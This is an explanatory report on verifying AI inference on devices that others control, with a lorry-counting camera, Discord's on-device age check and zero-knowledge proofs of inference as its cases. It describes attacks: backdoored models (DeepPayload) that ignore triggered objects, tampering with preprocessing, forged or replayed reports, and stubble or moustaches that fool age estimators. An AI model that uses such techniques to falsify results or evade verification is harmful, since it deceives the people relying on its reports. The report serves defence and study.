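# Verifying AI inference on devices that others control: tampering, falsified data and partial remedies

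## How a device turns a scene into a report, and where the report can be falsified

Edge devices are phones, cameras, vehicles and sensors that run a trained AI model where the data are collected, instead of sending the data to a data centre. Each run of the model on an input is called an inference. Often someone elsewhere, such as a hospital, an insurer or a city, acts on the result. That party usually cannot see the device and often does not own it. Whoever holds the device could alter the model, make up the result, or put something false in front of the lens.

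Verifying on-device inference means giving a distant party some grounds to accept or reject the result a device reports. The prover is the party that makes a claim about a computation, and the verifier is the party that decides whether to accept it. Researchers have tried cryptographic proofs, protected areas on chips, signed sensor data, random recomputation and comparison between neighbouring devices. Each method covers part of the process that turns a scene into a reported number.

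### A camera that counts lorries

Suppose a city wants to count the lorries using a residential street to decide whether to close it to through traffic. The city relies on a small camera that someone on the street has fixed to a window and controls. A model inside the camera identifies the lorries, and the camera sends the city a count every hour. The camera's owner might be a resident who wants the street closed, or someone who runs a haulage firm with a depot at the far end.

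Similar devices exist. Telraam, a Belgian traffic counter, began with a 2019 pilot in which residents of Kessel-Lo fixed cheap cameras to their houses (EU Urban Mobility Observatory, 2020). Oeko-Institut's *6,270 cars, 2,646 bikes, 1,199 pedestrians* reports that a Telraam in a Berlin window counted 6,270 cars and 2,518 heavy vehicles on a Wednesday in January. Citizens' groups use such counts to argue for traffic calming. Kurrant, a firm that covers and advises on city infrastructure, reports that Oxfordshire has roughly 80 of the sensors, around half of them privately owned. The county uses the data to judge whether its low-traffic neighbourhoods change how people travel. Most owners surely don't want to cheat, but some are supplying evidence in a dispute about their own street.

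*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 papers on attacks and defences, lists privacy, delay and bandwidth among the reasons to run the model on the camera. Delay matters most when a machine has to react at once. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a design for trustworthy inference on cheap microcontrollers, gives the example of a vehicle that brakes when its model detects a pedestrian. A lorry count can wait an hour, so privacy and cost are the deciding reasons there. Telraam's co-founder told Oeko-Institut that the device neither saves nor transfers images, and Kapernikov, a firm that worked on the detection software, explains in *Telraam* that only the detections need to be sent. This saves a lot of data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's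 denials*, one roadside camera made by the American company Flock took about 1.6 million images in 21 days. That is about 76,000 images a day, while a day's lorry count fits in two bytes.

But the same design prevents the simplest check. If the city had the images and a copy of the model, it could rerun the model on all the images, or on a random sample as a spot check, and compare the answers. Telraam keeps no images, so nobody can redo the count afterwards, not even an honest owner who wants to prove his honesty. Flock's cameras detect vehicles and plate-like shapes on the device, then send both the cropped pictures and the originals to the company's servers, which read the plates. Flock could therefore rerun the detection step, but the drawback is that it holds the pictures.

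### From the street to the number

The easiest way to falsify a report is to change the scene in front of the camera, which leaves the device itself working normally. An owner who wants a high count can have a friend drive a lorry past the window forty times, and one who wants a low count can park a van in front of the lens. An owner can also show the camera a different street on a screen, which security researchers call recapture. Ordinary scenes can produce errors too. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that the plate detector on that Flock camera once mistook a flag patch on a motorcyclist for a number plate, and Kapernikov says an earlier Telraam method often detected groups of cyclists as cars.

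Next, the sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. A cheat who opens the case can replace the camera module with a small computer that plays prerecorded video of a quiet day. The rest of the device cannot detect the swap unless the sensor authenticates itself.

Before the image reaches the model, ordinary code crops it, resizes it and adjusts the brightness. This preprocessing is a good target, perhaps because it looks too routine to attack. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2023 attack on phone apps that use ML Kit, Google's toolkit for running models on mobile devices. The attackers inserted code that changed image parameters before the image reached the model. The attack worked on 81.56% of 320 apps, or about 261, and required no knowledge of the model. On the lorry camera, an attacker could falsify the report with a few lines of code that crop out the lane nearest the depot.

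The model is a file of learned numbers and instructions for using them, and a person with access to the file can replace or edit it. DeepPayload, a 2021 attack in the same review, adds a small extra network to a finished model without retraining it. The altered model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the picture. The attack compromised 54 of 116 Android apps, and the added network recognised its trigger up to 93.5% of the time. A haulage firm could in principle use such an attack to make a camera skip lorries painted with a certain symbol, while tests with other lorries still gave correct results. These figures come from research on phone apps, so they show how exposed the files are, but not how often anyone does this to traffic counters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a paid provider may also quietly serve a smaller model than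 the one it advertises.

Once the model has run, the count is a number in memory that software can overwrite. Software can also report a count without running the model at all. Kiri and colleagues add that someone can forge a result by running the right program on a different device, running it with a different model, or stopping it halfway. Someone can also replay an old result, for example by sending a genuine count from the August holidays as if it were today's.

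The last step is transmission, and without protection, anyone on the network between the camera and the city can change the message. It is easier for the owner to send nothing in a week when the numbers are unwelcome. The reason for a missing report is hard to tell, because cameras also lose power, people move house, and, according to Oeko-Institut's account of Telraam, the device did not work in the dark.

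### Who might falsify the report

Some adversaries can reach more of this chain than others. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because a defence that stops one may do nothing against another.

A remote intruder, who has only a network connection, can try to intercept messages or log in to the device. Scott (2025), in *It's Way Too Easy To Hack License Plate Cameras, Researcher Finds*, reports that the security researcher Matt Brown found dozens of American plate-reading cameras whose video and logs anyone on the internet could view. Changing a count would require much more than the ability to view video, but a device that exposes its video gives reason to doubt the rest of its security.

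Malware is software that an attacker has installed on the device. Kiri and colleagues assume that it can take over everything outside the chip's protected area and issue false results. On the lorry camera, it could feed the model recorded footage, edit the model, invent counts and suppress reports. It cannot change what passes in front of the camera or rewire the sensor. The owner may be entirely honest, and would then reinstall the software if the city asked.

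The owner of a device can do everything malware can, and he can also open the case. He has a motive, and he can take as long as he likes and fail repeatedly without setting off an alarm. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* describes how the researcher Jon Gaines bought a second-hand Flock camera and gained enough access to install any software he wanted. Flock accepted the findings but replied that the situation is less straightforward for cameras in active use, and that its system has never suffered a real breach.

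*Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), reported jointly with WIRED, describes how a group calling itself stegan0gram took down a working camera in 2026 and copied its storage. The group found an encryption key in a readable part of the storage and used it to unlock recorded images and clips, but not the most sensitive data. Digital Trends notes that WIRED was able to run the recovered detection models on its own footage. Someone who wanted to cheat could likewise rehearse a staged scene against the real model until it produced the result he wanted. Neither Gaines nor stegan0gram is reported to have falsified a count, but they had to buy or steal the device, whereas an owner already has it.

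Having contractors rather than residents run the cameras changes the risk of false reports but doesn't remove it. New York State has contractors put low-resolution counting cameras on poles, according to the state transport department's *Traffic Count Camera FAQs*. A contractor probably cares less than a resident about how many lorries pass, but may still want to deliver a number for a day when the camera broke.

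The manufacturer comes before all of them, since it writes the software and chooses the chips. *Varovanie* (2026), an August 2026 public warning about road speed cameras from Slovakia's National Security Authority, describes the agency's examination of a borrowed NERO R-ONE. The software that processed the measurements differed from the software declared in the documents. The device also had remote access set up in advance, with settings that the user could not fully see. Certificates named a Cypriot company as the maker, but the authority found technological links to the Russian firm Simicon, as Politis' *Russian Technology Linked to ‘Cypriot’ Traffic Cameras in Slovakia* reports. Two of the devices were on trial, and the supplier was ordered to remove both, according to TASR's *Opposition Again Calls on Interior Minister to Resign Over Radar Cameras*. The supplier, Soitron, denied having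 lied to the interior minister. The warning lists security risks but does not allege any false speed readings. Still, police who checked the cameras against their documentation would have been relying on an inaccurate description.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single pixel or weight gives a very different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. The city can therefore hash the lorry-counting model it approved, keep the string, and later compare it with the hash of the model on the camera. However, something on the camera has to compute that second hash, and a dishonest program can send the correct string while running another model.

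A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that he keeps and a public key that he hands out. He uses the private key to compute a signature on the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If an intruder on the network changes "12 lorries" to "120 lorries" before the message reaches the city, the check fails. A signature does little to stop an owner who has copied the private key out of the camera, because he can sign any count he likes. Even if the key never leaves the camera, the camera will sign a false count if it was produced from false data. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) makes the general point that signing a measurement does not make it true.

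Signatures alone do not stop replay either, since last August's count still has a valid signature. The usual remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier sends and the device must include in what it signs. The verifier must then check that the nonce is there. The paper just mentioned reports a gap in this area in Project Veraison, software for checking evidence from devices. The test used an emulated security chip.

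Xia and colleagues describe a commitment as a short fingerprint that prevents the prover from changing the data but lets it reveal the data at chosen positions later. A hash alone doesn't hide data that have few possible values. If the camera published the hash of its daily count, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 10,000 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the camera hashes the count together with a long random number and reveals both later.

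For a whole day of images, the camera can use a Merkle tree. It hashes every image, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it sends to the city in the evening. The next morning the city picks images at random, and the camera supplies each one with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the top of the tree. With 76,000 images the path has 17 steps, so at 32 bytes a hash the extra evidence is 544 bytes per image. The city can recompute the detections in these images and knows that the owner could not have chosen the images after hearing the request. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a committed model gives a stated output on committed data without revealing the model or the data. But an owner who filmed a different street can commit to those images in the same way.

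### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Hashes and keys are only as trustworthy as the component that handles them, so chip makers build trusted execution environments, or TEEs. A TEE is a part of the chip isolated from all other software on the device, including the operating system. *RA-WEBs* (2024) defines a TEE by two functions, isolated execution and remote attestation, and counts the hardware's owner among the adversaries a TEE is meant to resist. On the lorry camera, a TEE would keep the signing key outside ordinary storage, so someone who copied that storage would not get the key.

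Attestation is a signed statement about what software the device is running. The standard description is Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Applied to the camera, one common arrangement works like this:

1. When the camera starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads everything else, and only then starts it.
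2. The bootloader hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for the counting program and the model file.
3. The city sends a nonce. A protected key signs the collected hashes together with the nonce.
4. The city checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with those of the versions it approved.

In the first two steps, each layer measures the next before handing over control, so altered software has no chance to supply its own measurement.

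The city accepts the signing key because the manufacturer has signed a certificate stating that the corresponding public key belongs to a genuine device. There may be several certificates in a chain, each signed with the key that the next one up certifies, and at the top is a root key that the city stored beforehand.

Android phones have a working system of this kind, which certifies that a particular key is in protected hardware and describes the state in which the phone started. Before Android 7.0 introduced it, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, a remote server could not reliably tell whether a key was in protected hardware. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells app makers to check the certificate chain on a separate server, because a compromised phone could approve its own forgery. They must also check a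 list of revoked certificates. Google finds leaked keys on social media and public sites, and typically revokes them within several days of discovery, sometimes later. Until then, a forger can use them. Phones that launch with Android 16 receive their attestation keys remotely instead of at the factory, which Google says prevents such leaks.

If every check passes, the app maker learns that its key is in hardware "that Google believes to be secure", and the chain ends with that belief. The city with its lorry camera would likewise rely on the manufacturer's competence and honesty, and after the Slovak case it might want an independent assessment.

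The verifier would also be relying on the hardware to resist attacks by its owner. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in someone else's hands. Physical attacks on TEEs target the signing key, and anyone who steals it can sign false attestations. Even when the key is safe, according to Kiri and colleagues, attestation certifies what software is installed but guarantees nothing about what the device then computes. Proof of execution extends attestation to cover a particular run and its output.

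### One claim, three questions

The claim that reaches the city can be written as y = M(x), where x is the sensor data, M is the model and y is the result. For the Berlin window, x would be the day's images and y would be 2,518 heavy vehicles. M should stand for the whole program from pixels to number, including the preprocessing and the rule against counting the same lorry twice in successive images. If M were only the neural network, a check of M would miss the cropped lane.

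To check that M was the right model, the city needs a hash or commitment for the version it approved, and some reason to think that this version ran. The altered model that ignores marked lorries fails this check, and so does the undeclared software in the Slovak speed camera. A model that passes may still count badly, because the approved version may itself confuse cyclists with cars.

Another question is whether the device computed y from x. An invented count fails this test even if the approved model is stored unaltered on the camera. The city can settle the question by recomputing y if it has x, or by using zero-knowledge proofs or TEEs if it does not.

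A report can be false even when the model runs correctly, because the input x may not show the real scene. Suppose the owner feeds the camera a film of an empty street. The approved model returns zero while forty lorries go past outside, yet y = M(x) is true and can be accompanied by a valid proof. Mathematical checks on M, x and y cannot expose this, because they don't establish what happened on the street. The city also needs input authenticity, which means that the data came from the claimed sensor, at the claimed time, unaltered. The time condition rules out replaying a correct computation from another day. Input authenticity is still not enough, because a real camera pointed at a screen can meet all these conditions without recording the street.

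The three questions can't be applied to a report that is withheld, because there is no claim to test. The city can make gaps visible by requiring one numbered report for every hour, but it then needs a rule for handling them. If it treats every missing hour as suspicious, it will accuse people whose cameras don't work in the dark. If it ignores missing hours, the haulage firm can hide its lorries by switching the camera off when they go out.

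## Discord's age check: a model that runs on the user's own phone

Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, has more than 200 million monthly users, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2026). To enter an adults-only channel, a user may have to record a short video of their face. A model on the user's own phone estimates their age from the video, and the phone sends off the result. A 15-year-old who wants to pass for 18 has a motive to cheat and controls the phone, much like the haulage firm with its own lorry camera.

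### What leaves the phone

Discord's main partner for these checks is k-ID, a Singapore firm that has no age-estimation algorithm of its own, according to Biometric Update's *Discord age assurance vendor trial raises questions about transparency*. k-ID brings in other companies to do the estimating, including Privately, whose model runs on the user's device and returns a "vector", which in computing usually means a list of numbers. k-ID promises in its privacy policy that it receives only the results. PocketGamer.biz's *Discord revamps age verification checks* quotes Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, as saying that firms like k-ID then "pass us a signal containing your age group".

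So in the claim y = M(x), Discord receives only y, the age group. The video x stays on the phone, where the model M also runs. Discord tells users that neither it nor its vendors ever receive the face scan, and that nobody stores the video. As with the Telraam counter, no input remains from which anyone could recompute the result.

Discord has a good reason to collect so little data, because attackers can't steal face images from it that it never received. In September 2025 attackers compromised an outside customer-support system that handled Discord's age appeals and other tickets. EFF reports that they accessed the government IDs, selfies and other sensitive data of roughly 70,000 users.

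### From the February announcement to the September launch

Discord already checked ages in the UK and Australia, where the law requires it. In February 2026 it announced that it would extend teen settings to all users worldwide by default, starting in early March, and that users would have to show they were adults to lift them. Many users were furious. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* soon reported a claim that a computer-generated face could pass the check. Other people reportedly used no face and passed off made-up reports as real.

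Later that month Discord postponed the rollout to the second half of the year. Vishnevskiy admitted in Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that the company had explained its plans badly, leaving many people believing that everyone would need a face scan. He also announced a new rule that any partner offering facial age estimation must do it entirely on the device. Persona, which Discord had tried out in the UK in January, did not meet the rule, and Discord dropped it.

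Privacy International's *Discord pushes back age verification after security risks revealed* gives another version, in which Discord planned to use Persona until security researchers found some of Persona's website code exposed on the open internet. Biometric Update reports that the backlash also brought concentrated but unsuccessful attempts to breach Persona's system. Both accounts can be true, because exposed code doesn't mean that face data was stolen. But the failed attacks on Persona are no evidence about the check on the phone, because cheating that check doesn't require breaking into anyone else's computers.

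Discord's new rule addressed the privacy complaint but not forgery, and it ruled out designs that let a company check the user's face directly. Discord also promised to publish how many users it asked to verify, which methods they used and how often its automatic system determined a user's age. It didn't promise to publish the number of forged checks, which it would have trouble counting.

In June and July, Discord tested credit cards, Google Wallet and a second on-device face check from Incode. The global launch came in late September. Discord now sorts accounts into adult, teen or unconfirmed using account signals, such as how long the account has existed and what kinds of communities it belongs to. The company says it doesn't look at messages or calls, and that the sorting is as accurate as biometric methods can be. GamesRadar+'s *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully"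 controversial age verification system anyway* reports that the company also concedes no model is perfect. McConvey (2026), in *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks*, says k-ID handles the minority who still need confirmation.

Discord expects that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age. That figure includes people who never encounter the age check, because most users, as Discord explained in February, never try to open age-restricted content. It is therefore neither an accuracy rate nor the share of users whose age the signals establish. Ten percent of 200 million users would still be 20 million people.

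For verification, the move to account signals matters more than the percentage. Discord's own computers recorded the day an account was opened, and no software on a user's phone can change that record, though a teenager can still borrow an older cousin's account. EFF objects that inferring age from behaviour widens data collection. The objection is fair, because Discord relies less on the phone by using more of what it already knows about the user.

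### Why a forged report looks like a real one

To report that a user is an adult, the genuine app sends the server a message made from the video, the app's own code, and whatever keys and random numbers it has. All of these are on a phone that the user controls, so someone with enough skill can write a different program that produces messages of the same form without running the model.

The server can check only the message. If the imitations are statistically identical to the messages that real adults' phones send, any test of the message alone accepts both at the same rate. A test that accepts 99% of honest adults also accepts 99% of these imitations, and a test strict enough to reject half of the imitations also rejects half of the honest adults. The server can do better only if it has information that the forger cannot reproduce.

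Several ordinary precautions don't prove that the phone ran the model. Encrypting the message protects it from strangers on the network, but here the forger is the sender. A nonce stops him from replaying an old answer, but his program can read the new nonce and include it as the real app does. A secret key hidden in the app's code works until somebody finds it. Requiring a longer report, such as a vector instead of a single word, gives the forger more to imitate and will defeat careless attempts.

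Such measures are still worth having. A company can change the format of its reports and block a forgery that is going around. Most 15-year-olds can't write the next forgery, but they may not have to, because one capable person can write a program that thousands of others can use.

A more durable defence is to make the report depend on a key that the user cannot use freely. Protected hardware would hold the key and use it to sign only answers that the approved program had produced. If the hardware signed anything it was given, a forger could submit the word "adult", and the signature would show only that the message came from a real phone. Attestation can provide part of the needed assurance by showing which software holds the key. In February Discord told users which data would stay on their phones, but did not explain how Discord would know that the model had run.

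If Discord required such a key, people with old phones or altered operating systems might fail the check through no fault of their own, and Discord would have to rely on phone makers to vouch for their hardware. Some of the options Discord added in September already rely on other companies in a simpler way. Apple or Google can pass on the age range attached to a user's account, and the payment company Stripe can confirm that an adult owns a credit card. The teenager cannot produce these statements himself, but he might use his mother's card.

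Users also have to trust the company. EFF complains that the platforms are closed-source and that audits are limited, so users can't confirm that images of their faces stay on their phones. Publishing the code would let outsiders check this, but it would also show forgers exactly what a genuine report looks like, so a company whose only defence is secrecy will be reluctant to publish it. With a protected key, the report would be hard to forge even if the code were public.

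### An honest report on a false face

Even on a phone that nobody has tampered with, the approved model can give the wrong age because of the image from the camera, and a hardware key would sign that wrong answer too.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, measured how easily this happens. They tested seven models that can estimate age on three public collections of face photographs, with the pass mark set at 13, a common minimum age on social media. They digitally added stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up to photographs of children below that age, keeping the additions crude to approximate what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics.

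Before any alteration, the models correctly placed 87.9% of the children under 13. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of these correct results that became wrong after the change. Stubble flipped 20.8% of them on average. Out of 1,000 children under 13, about 880 would have failed the check without stubble, and roughly 180 of those would have passed with it. Lipstick flipped 9.9% and the moustache 2.5%. When an image generator drew the stubble more realistically, the rate rose to 36.3%.

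Results varied widely around this average. Stubble flipped 61.4% of the correct results from one model, MiVOLO, on one collection of photographs, while the lowest figure for LLaVA-1.6, a general model that answers questions about images, was 0.2%. A model's accuracy on unaltered faces was a poor guide to how often stubble fooled it. LLaVA-1.6 was wrong by 3.2 years on average on those faces and a specialised model called ViT-Age by 3.3, yet stubble flipped between 10% and 37% of ViT-Age's correct results and at most 7.3% of LLaVA's. A vendor that publishes only its average error therefore omits what a verifier most needs to know about cheats. The effect also differed between groups, with stubble flipping 24.0% of results for Indian children and 13.9% for East Asian children.

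Sarridis and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training small classifiers on top of the existing models, with altered pictures making up as little as 1% of the under-age examples. With the best training method, MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble fell to 3.7%, about 31 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. But the test used the same kinds of drawing as the training, so it doesn't show how the repaired model would handle a new kind of disguise.

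The 20.8% figure is not the failure rate of Discord's check, because Privately's model was not among the seven, no child wore the stubble, and a deployed service can combine the face with other signals. Discord's adult channels also have an age limit of 18 rather than 13. That may make cheating easier, since many of those who want to get in are 16 or 17 and need the model to overestimate their age by only a year or two.

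There is less evidence from actual children. Euronews (2026) reports that the charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. According to Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to bypass and 32% had bypassed one. One mother said a platform verified her 12-year-old son as 15 after he drew on a moustache.

The industry's reply, AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*, argues that these numbers are weak evidence about facial age estimation, and on this point it is largely right. The most common trick, used by 13% of the children, was entering a false date of birth, which doesn't involve a face. 9% had used someone else's login and 8% someone else's device. The drawn moustaches came up only in the focus groups, so nobody knows how common they are. AVPA adds that a system fooled by a drawn moustache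 is a bad deployment, because credible liveness detection should catch it.

Liveness detection tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. It should help against photographs and screens, but it's less clear that it would help against a boy who uses an eyebrow pencil to look older, since he is a living person. If the check runs on the phone, the phone also reports its result, so someone who can forge the reported age can forge that result too.

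Neither liveness detection nor a better model helps when an adult takes the check for a child. The face is live and the age estimate may be perfect, but the face doesn't belong to the person who will use the account. Internet Matters found that 26% of parents had allowed a child to get around an age check, and AVPA notes that 17% had actively helped. The *Report on the use of age assurance* from Ofcom, the UK regulator, offers early findings, not final conclusions, about how well age checks work.

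### What a company gains by seeing the face

The obvious alternative is to send the selfie to a server and run the model there. Persona, whose age estimation the gaming platform Roblox uses, was not fully on-device when Discord tested it. A company that runs the model on its own computers knows which version ran and what it returned, so the user can no longer forge the result. The company can also compare selfies to detect, for example, one face opening fifty accounts, and it can run a corrected model on old videos after discovering a weakness.

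The video still comes from the user's phone, however. A user can send a server a computer-generated face or footage of a child in make-up, just as they can present either to a local model. The server has more material to check for signs of fakery, and a cheating user cannot inspect or switch off the software that checks it. This is a real advantage, but it does not prove that the camera filmed the account's owner.

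Roblox invited NBC News to watch children try to fool its age check. Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts* reports that the system correctly placed a nine-year-old wearing a bad fake moustache in the nine-to-15 band. The band is so wide that the moustache could have added five years to the estimate without changing the result. Roblox also cites laboratory tests with an average error of 1.4 years for users under 18. That is far better than a typed date of birth, but with errors of that size, some 17-year-olds will pass for 18 even when they aren't trying to fool the check.

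Running the check on a server means users must send video of their faces to a company. Privacy International calls such a collection a honeypot, and Discord's users already knew the risk from the 2025 breach. Deleting the data promptly reduces that risk, and Discord says that all data from its UK test of Persona were deleted once verification was complete. But deletion also removes part of the benefit of using a server. If a 13-year-old is found a month later using an account marked as adult, no video remains to show whether the model erred or someone else sat for the check. Roblox keeps monitoring how users behave and asks for a new selfie when the behaviour doesn't fit the recorded age.

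## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and what they leave unproved

Discord has to choose between a check on the phone, which the user can forge, and a check on a server, which requires a video of the user's face. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to choose. The phone would run the model, keep the video, and send Discord the age group and a proof that the approved model produced it. Discord could check the proof without seeing the face.

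Researchers have developed these proofs mostly for large language models on company servers. The company is the prover and its customer is the verifier, who can't otherwise tell whether a cheaper model wrote the answer. zkLLM, a 2024 system, can prove runs of models with up to 13 billion weights (the numbers a model learns). Several faster systems have followed. The mathematics is the same when the prover is a phone or a window camera, but the computation is much harder for such a device to handle.

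### The statement behind the proof

In the claim y = M(x), the model M consists of an architecture A, which lists the layers and their sizes, and the weights W. The architecture is public and the weights can stay secret. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, Com(W), and for each run proves this statement:

> Given A, x, y and Com(W), there exist weights W that open the commitment and make A produce y on input x.

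Weights open a commitment if the prover computed the commitment from them. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) write the check as Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π), which accepts or rejects the proof π. If the input x is also private, a commitment to x can replace it.

For the lorry camera, A is the design of the detector, x is the day's images and y is the count. If the city holds a commitment to the weights it approved, an owner who edits those weights, or who changes the count from 120 lorries to 12 after the model has run, has no true statement to prove. He could still produce a false proof by luck. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which describes a way to prove a language model layer by layer, bounds that chance at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

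### Turning a neural network into checkable arithmetic

Neural networks usually work with decimal fractions, but proofs work with whole numbers, so the prover uses fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying every weight by a fixed factor and rounding. With a factor of 65,536, a weight of 0.37 becomes 24,248. The proof system does all its sums modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 101, 60 + 50 gives 9. This number system is called a finite field, and it suits proofs because a random test in it has a small, calculable probability of missing an error.

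Most of the work in a network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Checking a product can be much cheaper than computing it, as a test named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows. Let P have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let Q have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product R has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier checks the claim like this:

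1. Pick a random pair of numbers v, say (2, 3).
2. Multiply Q by v, which gives (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38).
3. Multiply P by that result, which gives (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236).
4. Multiply the claimed R by v, which gives (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3) = (104, 236). The results agree, so accept.

If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given 239, and the verifier would have rejected the claim. The verifier would accept this false claim only if the second number in v happened to be zero, which has a chance of 1 in p. No false product has a higher chance of being accepted. With a 31-bit prime, that chance is about one in two billion.

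For 2×2 matrices the test saves no work, because it needs 12 multiplications and computing the product needs only 8. But the number of multiplications grows with the square of the matrix size for the test and with the cube for ordinary matrix multiplication. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications and the full product about 69 billion.

The prover has to commit to his numbers before he learns the random challenge. If he knew beforehand that v would be (2, 3), he could claim a bottom row of (46, 48), which is wrong but also gives 236.

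Freivalds' test requires the verifier to hold all three matrices, which is impractical if one of them contains billions of secret weights. The sumcheck protocol removes this requirement. For example, the bottom-right entry of R is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50. The line r(t) = 3 + t gives the row (3, 4) at t = 0 and t = 1, and the line c(t) = 6 + 2t gives the column (6, 8) at the same points. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends g(t) = 18 + 12t + 2t². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50, then picks a random value such as t = 5 and finds g(5) = 128. The prover must now use his commitments to show that r(5) = 8 and c(5) = 16, whose product is 128.

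A prover who claimed 51 would have to send a different curve. Two different quadratic curves meet in at most two points, so a check at a random t misses the false claim with a probability of at most 2 in p. Xia and colleagues explain that a sum of 2ⁿ terms needs n rounds, so 4,096 terms take 12. At the end, the verifier needs only one value from each committed table. In a zero-knowledge version, random masks keep even those values from revealing anything about the weights.

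Between the multiplications, a network applies functions that are awkward to express as sums and products, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. The system fixes tables of inputs and outputs for these functions in advance, and the prover shows that every input-output pair in the computation appears in the relevant table. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries each. For GELU, a smooth curve that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses most negative ones, using the table introduces an average error of 0.026%.

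In the proofs described so far, the verifier has to supply random numbers, called challenges, during the proof. Most systems avoid this by computing each challenge as a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point. The prover can't choose the hash, and the whole exchange becomes one file that anyone can check later.

### What proofs cost on a server

Proofs take a lot of computation to produce but little to check. Most of the figures below come from the systems' developers, and Xia and colleagues collected those in the first four rows. A token is a word or part of a word, and a GPU is the kind of processor that usually runs large AI models.

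| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Up to 174 tokens a minute | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Up to 86 tokens a minute | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |
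| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

The rows are hard to compare because zkLLM's 803 seconds cover a single reading of a prompt, while DeepProve's rates cover whole generated texts, and the machines and security levels differ. Xia and colleagues also ran some of the provers themselves. On their server, DeepProve proved 57 tokens a minute for the 270-million-weight model, compared with the 64 its developers had reported for the same setting. A public version of zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer of a 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, almost twice the published time for a model nearly double the size.

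The Gemma 4 figure comes from a technical blog post by Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million of funding in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the post as calling the numbers "alpha results". The prover handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time and converts the matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. Attestable did not name its proof system or say how much memory the prover needs. The first omission is more serious, because outsiders cannot work out how hard it would be to forge a proof without knowing which proof system was used.

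FlashProve, released in November, is much easier to examine. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic built it with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and published the code. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, which keeps the work down, but proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. A proof for 1,024 tokens is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Before the first proof, the prover spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, but that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

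Much of the overhead comes from replacing fast, imprecise arithmetic with exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the network, and these far outnumber the weights. In the zkLLM runs, recomputing these values took 32% of the proving time at 1,024 tokens and 44% at 2,048. Other checks take less computation, such as repeating the inference on another machine or comparing fingerprints of the model's internal values, but they require an honest second party or give only statistical assurance.

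### What a phone or a small board could prove

A camera on a window in Kessel-Lo won't have an H100, so the most relevant figures come from tests of small networks on ordinary processors, though these were not phone processors.

noze cites a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues, in which one processor core proved a run of VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.2 million weights, in 2.2 seconds. At that speed one core would need 46 hours to prove the 76,000 images that a Flock camera takes in a day. The test pictures were also tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels is 300 times larger, and the work in this kind of network grows roughly with the number of pixels. A single frame might therefore take 11 minutes.

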